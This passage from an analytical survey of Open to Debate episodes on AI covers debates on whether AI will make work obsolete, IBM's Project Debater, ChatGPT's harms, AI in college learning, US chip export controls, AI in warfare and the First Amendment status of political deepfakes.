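Donvan moderated "Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" at Johns Hopkins University's Bloomberg Center in Washington on February 25, 2026, and the episode came out on March 6, according to Open to Debate's *The Hopkins Forum* (2026). Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of a basic income, argued yes alongside Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel Prize with Acemoglu. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued no alongside Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI.

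The audience sided with Chris Hughes and Chowdhury, voting no by 62 percent to 21 at the end of the debate, according to Politico's *Playbook PM*. The series usually declares the side with the larger swing the winner, but Politico did not give the first vote, so the swing can't be calculated from its report. Yang and Johnson would have had the larger swing if "no" had started more than 41 points ahead.

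The wording helped the "no" side. Open to Debate introduced the subject with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate about a quarter of the global labor market. That would be a disaster for many people, but three quarters of the market would remain, and few would call that obsolete. The series summarized the "no" case more weakly than it needed to. It said the drive to work had stayed powerful through earlier revolutions, but people who want to work still need someone to pay them.

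Yang has made his case in stronger terms elsewhere. South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?* quotes him predicting a "job-killing tsunami." In Seattle Magazine's *Andrew Yang*, he said he took up the subject in 2015 after reading a book by Andy Stern, a union leader who expected technology to eliminate his own members' jobs. Yang wrote in an email to supporters that the Federal Reserve classes about 44 percent of American jobs as routine, so machines could in theory take them over. In practice, machines may not take over all of these jobs, because a routine job usually includes some tasks that aren't routine, and an employer has to find the machine cheaper as well as capable.

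Johnson's position is subtler. The Hamilton Project, a Brookings program, had scheduled him to speak that same afternoon with Acemoglu and their colleague David Autor about what Brookings' *AI + work* (2026) called "pro-worker AI." The two views are compatible, because if companies are steering AI toward replacing people, that is a reason both to expect less work and to change course.

In 2018, Mounk had to imagine a machine that could do all kinds of tasks. The announcement for the 2026 debate listed existing systems that wrote code, diagnosed diseases and designed buildings. Worry had also shifted toward higher-paid workers. Yang now considers coders more at risk than truck drivers, and a reader commenting on the announcement complained that debates about AI and jobs focus on people with degrees. The appeal to history had changed least. Polyakova used it in 2018, and it was still central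 to the case for "no" in 2026.

Yang also connects job losses with political violence and unrest, much as Bremmer and Mounk did. Mounk returned to AI's political effects in Hopkins at Home's *AI's Impact on Democracy, Education, and Public Life*, a talk that followed up the February debate. The talk's description covers universities, government services and new tools for disrupting civic life.

Open to Debate considered investors' gains in *Will the AI Bubble Burst?*, released on April 16, 2026. Ryan Cummings of Stanford argued yes, and the venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland argued no. The yes side held that valuations had outpaced fundamentals and that computing and energy costs threatened profits. The other side responded that businesses across the economy already used AI.

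### What executives say about layoffs

Executives' statements about layoffs are weak evidence of what AI is doing to jobs. Bremmer told the 2018 audience that over 95 percent of the CEOs he spoke to expected to make more money with fewer people within ten years. In April 2026 the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, said many companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs, according to Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026). Senator Mark Warner said CEOs were publicly playing down the cuts they had in mind. If both are right, companies exaggerate AI's role in past layoffs and understate the layoffs they are planning.

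## Debates on ChatGPT, deepfakes and government controls

In February 2019, Donvan moderated a debate between Project Debater, an IBM system built to argue, and Harish Natarajan, a champion of university debating competitions. Open to Debate and IBM arranged the match. The motion was "We should subsidize preschools," and each side had 15 minutes to prepare. More than three years later, Donvan read out an AI system's answer in the 2022 debate on harm and good.

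Project Debater argued for the motion, citing research on how preschool helps poor children. It built its speeches by searching billions of sentences from newspapers and journals for claims and evidence. Natarajan accepted that preschool could do good but argued that public money is limited and that much of the subsidy would go to middle-class families rather than the poorest children. He won with a swing of 17 points.

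| | First vote | Second vote | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The starting positions could explain nearly all of the machine's apparent heavy defeat. If each debater had converted a quarter of the other's supporters and the undecided had stayed undecided, the For side would have finished at 62.5 percent and the Against side at 29.5, almost exactly the real result. But the totals fit just as well if Natarajan converted 17 percent of the audience and Project Debater converted nobody. More of the audience said Project Debater had improved their knowledge of the subject than said Natarajan had.

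### Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?

Open to Debate released *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* on February 24, 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who had founded a machine-learning company, argued yes. Keith Teare, a technology entrepreneur who runs the investment company SignalRank, argued no.

Marcus bases his case on how ChatGPT works. A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words are likely to follow others, and it writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. This basic process doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a false answer can sound as fluent as a correct one. Marcus had warned in Scientific American that such systems were unreliable and could produce an "avalanche of misinformation." He also told Ian Bremmer, one of the winners of the 2018 automation debate, that language models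 were "special in their unreliability," according to GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*.

One argument is that honest users get bad answers, such as wrong medical advice, and believe them. The other is that propagandists don't mind if the text is false, as long as it is cheap and convincing. Better models weaken the first argument but could strengthen the second.

Open to Debate advertised the episode with a newsletter written in ChatGPT's voice. The newsletter also previewed Teare's argument that a system able to process so much data could help with problems in health care and the environment. In the debate, his case also relied on people's ability to use the tool sensibly.

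In an exchange that a viewer transcribed in a comment on the Open to Debate video, Donvan asked Teare to respond to Marcus's claim that ChatGPT threatened democracy. Teare compared this with claims that people with right-wing views threaten democracy, and said both assume that democracy can't survive a wide range of opinion, including conspiracy theories and lies. He gave the example of an internet theory that, because he had been a leftist as a student, his whole business career was a secret pursuit of revolution. He said ChatGPT had learned from the good and the bad in what people write, and that human beings were the cause of the trouble.

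Donvan reminded Teare that Marcus had been talking about ChatGPT's voice, which is so calm and authoritative that people may feel no need to check what it tells them. Teare agreed and said he wouldn't use ChatGPT for news analysis or an essay on Hobbes and Locke, but he thought people were clever enough to tell its good uses from its bad ones.

Teare first pointed out that lies are old, which Marcus hadn't denied. He then made a large concession by accepting that this source of error is unusually easy to trust. His remaining argument was his confidence in users, and it is hard to see the basis for it. Someone who knows Hobbes well can spot a bad summary of his work, but the person most likely to ask for a summary is a student who doesn't know Hobbes well enough to notice the errors.

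Teare could concede all of this and still be right about whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Marcus had to show that the harms outweigh the hours saved and the useful answers, not just that they are real. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, neither man had much data on the harms or the benefits. Several viewers who commented thought Marcus had won easily. Others replied that friends and websites give bad medical advice too.

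### Will generative AI enhance or stunt college learning?

Marcus debated a narrower version of the question on October 27, 2026, when Donvan moderated "Will Generative AI Enhance or Stunt College Learning?" before an audience in Baltimore. Open to Debate lists Marcus on the "stunt" side with Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing harmful algorithms. Ravi Pendse, the chief information officer of the University of Michigan, and Edward Maloney, who directs Georgetown University's center for new teaching methods, argued the "enhance" side.

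The case for "stunt" is that students learn by doing the difficult part themselves, so a student who has a chatbot draft the argument of an essay may hand in a better essay but learn less from it. The case for "enhance" is that AI can tutor each student individually and improve study habits, and that graduates will need to know how to use it at work. The work argument is weaker than the tutoring one, because a student can become very good at using AI while learning less history or chemistry.

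Both sides could be right about different students, or about the same student at different times, so averages from controlled trials are useful. In one experiment, students who had access to ordinary generative AI during a learning task learned more and enjoyed the work more than students without it. They spent about as long on the task overall, but 10 percent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information.

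This is evidence for "enhance," and it suggests that students can hand over some of the drafting to AI without learning less. But the result comes from a single task and may not hold for a whole degree. The students who had used AI also broke the rules against using it on the test more often, which supports the critics' worry that AI encourages cheating. How students use AI may matter more than whether they use it, but the motion did not include that option.

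### Can chip controls keep the United States ahead of China?

Donvan has also moderated debates on what governments should do about AI. One, held at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore on May 14, 2025, was about whether the United States could outpace China in AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and Will Hurd, a former congressman, CIA officer and OpenAI board member, argued that it could. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, and Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, argued that it could not. Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* noted that the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports that same week, just before the rule took effect.

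Export controls are meant to exploit a bottleneck in the supply of chips. Training a leading AI model takes a very large number of specialized chips. American companies design the best ones, a Taiwanese company makes them, and the machines that print the smallest circuits come almost entirely from Europe. If the United States and its allies refuse to sell the chips and the machines, Chinese companies have to use fewer or weaker chips, and they need more time and electricity to train each new model.

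Gorman's best evidence came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models had surprised American competitors that winter. In *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*, Mitchell (2025) reports that she quoted its chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem but the chip bans were. She thought the effect would compound, because a company that falls behind on one generation of models starts the next from further back.

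Thornton drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. In The Debrief's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War*, she argued that the controls had "massively incentivized" Chinese engineers to find ways around them, citing the company as an example. Triolo added that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to cooperate with one another and made them more competitive. Under the argument that controls backfire, Chinese companies have little reason to buy worse domestic chips while they can buy American ones, but once they can't, they become customers of a domestic industry that may eventually catch up.

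DeepSeek can't settle the matter, because a shortage can hold a company back and make it more inventive at the same time. Triolo said most experts put Chinese companies only three months behind, and he took this as a sign that the controls weren't working. But the size of the gap doesn't show what the controls did to it. Measured in months,

$$\text{lead} = \text{lead without controls} + \text{delay from scarce chips} - \text{time regained through the response}.$$

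If the lead over China would have been one month without controls, and the controls set China back four months but provoked a response that recovered two, then they tripled the lead to three months. If the lead would have been five months, and the controls set China back one month but provoked a response that recovered three, then the lead is also three months, but the controls backfired. Nobody on stage had a good estimate of what the lead would have been without controls.

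The sides also had different timescales in mind. Controls limit China's chip supply at once, while a domestic chip industry takes years to build, so controls look best to someone who expects the contest to be over soon, as Hurd did. He compared AI to nuclear fission and said the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain an enormous advantage. Thornton talked in her closing statement about a long competition that would matter to the debaters' children. A later Chinese recovery matters much less if Hurd is right about the timing, but if he is wrong, the United States may have helped create its strongest competitor.

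Thornton asked whether the controls' benefits justified their drawbacks. She said American companies would be giving up China, a third of the world technology market, and that allies who didn't see China as an enemy resented having to take part. She and Triolo also worried that the controls had made Taiwan, already the most sensitive issue between the two countries, even more sensitive, because the island produces the chips they were fighting over.

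Hurd replied that Chinese companies such as TikTok operated freely in the United States while American companies couldn't operate in China, and that with fair treatment there would be no need for the debate. He overstated both points, since Apple and Tesla do a great deal of business in China, and Congress had voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. He was more careful when an audience member asked about China's advantage in data, conceding that the United States would always have less because of "a little thing called civil liberties." He hoped that better algorithms would make up for it.

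Gorman said Americans couldn't let an autocratic government define such an important technology, and described a model that changed the subject when people asked it about Xi Jinping or Tiananmen Square. (The newsletter identifies this model as ChatGPT, almost certainly by mistake, since DeepSeek's model was the one known for avoiding those subjects.)

The debaters raised existential risk without prompting from the moderator, unlike in 2016. Hurd spoke of AI so powerful that people would struggle to control it. He conceded that America might not get it right, but was certain the Chinese government wouldn't. Triolo answered that the controls had so far prevented any real collaboration on AI safety between the two countries, just as artificial general intelligence was coming within reach. Thornton asked who would stop AI from doing major damage to humanity if the two biggest AI powers didn't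 work together.

Triolo's claim goes a little too far, since Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, with the controls in force, that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Hurd's argument has a bigger gap. A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country gives up some of that lead to be careful, and a country that believes everything depends on getting there first has a strong reason not to. Open to Debate reported no vote in its account of the evening.

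### Weapons, monopolies and cameras

Governments also use AI themselves, and the hardest case is war. Donvan moderated the series' 2025 debate on AI in warfare, "Wartime Kill Decisions: Human or AI?", which was released that October. Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine officer, argued for human decisions. The other debaters included Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Open to Debate released it again on April 9, 2026, because both sides in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel had made heavy use of drones and AI targeting. Soldiers probably won't face as clear a choice as the title suggests, because an officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a machine's list may be making the decision only in a legal sense.

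Keen's 2016 complaint that a few companies would own AI came up again in a debate on breaking up Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Podcast Reports announced it for December 4, 2025, with Donvan as moderator. Supporters of a breakup held that the companies stifle competition and exploit people's data. Opponents held that breaking them up could weaken the country against foreign competitors and harm national security. The opponents' argument uses Hurd's fear of losing to China to defend large companies. This makes regulation difficult, because a government in a race would least want to weaken the companies with the most power over AI.

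In October 2026 Donvan moderated a debate over whether cities should remove Flock Safety's cameras, which photograph passing cars and their license plates to help the police. Benn Jordan, a YouTube educator and activist, argued for removing them, and Ramin Fatehi, the chief prosecutor of Norfolk, Virginia, argued for keeping them. Supporters said the cameras help solve crimes and need only stronger oversight, while critics feared mass surveillance.

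### Should deepfakes count as protected political speech?

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did. On November 13, 2026, ten days after the midterm elections, Donvan moderated a debate at Arizona State University in Phoenix on whether the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting free speech, should protect political deepfakes.

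Open to Debate lists Robert Corn-Revere and Nina Jankowicz as arguing for protection, and Susan Benesch and Ryan Calo as arguing against it. Corn-Revere is chief counsel of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. Benesch founded the Dangerous Speech Project, and Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington. Jankowicz once ran the Department of Homeland Security's short-lived board on disinformation, so it is surprising that she argued for protection, if the listing is correct.

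American law gives the side for protection a strong start, because the Supreme Court has never treated a statement as unprotected merely because it is false. *Digital Doppelgängers*, a law review article on deepfakes, sets out three cases that matter here:

- *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) lets public officials win a defamation suit only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.
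- *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) lets the state punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker means to cause it immediately and is likely to succeed.
- *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honors.

*Sullivan* would often allow the victim of a deepfake to sue for defamation, since whoever makes a fake video of a senator taking a bribe knows that it is false. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and the election may be days away. Defamation law also doesn't cover a fake that flatters a candidate, such as a video of a rescue that never happened. *Brandenburg* rarely applies, because few deepfakes call for a riot. That leaves *Alvarez* as the main obstacle to a law against deepfakes as such.

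A scholar interviewed in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* called the decision "pretty precarious," because only four justices joined the lead opinion and few of the justices who decided the case remain on the court. The scholar also thought the court would probably have upheld a narrower law against lying about medals for commercial gain. The lead opinion suggested that the government could expose false claims by publishing a database of medal winners. Nobody can publish a database of everything a candidate never said, so answering lies with facts works less well against deepfakes.

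FIRE argues that AI is a means of communication like the printing press, and that the First Amendment covers what people make with it. The group accepts that a particular deepfake can lose protection, just as an email can. It objects to broad bans because many deepfakes are satire or parody that isn't meant to fool anyone, and it cites a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris as an example. California passed laws against election deepfakes, but their opponents won in federal court in August 2025. *Before the Truth Puts on Its Shoes* (2025), an article in the University of Baltimore's law review, covers the state's defeat.

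Open to Debate introduced the debate with the example of a fake video of a presidential candidate that goes viral days before an election. The case against protecting such videos is that they look like evidence, whereas voters are used to discounting what politicians say about one another. By the time experts have shown that a video is fake, people may already have voted.

The two sides may be closer than the motion suggests, because even protected speech can be regulated. A court can uphold a restriction that is narrow enough and serves an important enough purpose. A law against fake videos that give voters the wrong election date might pass that test, but a law against all misleading videos of politicians almost certainly wouldn't. In practice, the dispute is over the burden of proof. The government must justify each restriction if deepfakes are protected. Otherwise, people who make parodies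 have to trust officials, including some they mock, to recognize parody.

It is also unclear how much such laws achieve. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, reported for NPR that rules in Michigan and other states may not change what people see. A state can punish a campaign within its borders, but voters there can still see the same video when it is posted from elsewhere.

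The listener polls closed in November for the deepfake debate, the college debate and the AI agents debate, which Jeff Berman moderated instead of Donvan. A search found no published results for any of the polls.
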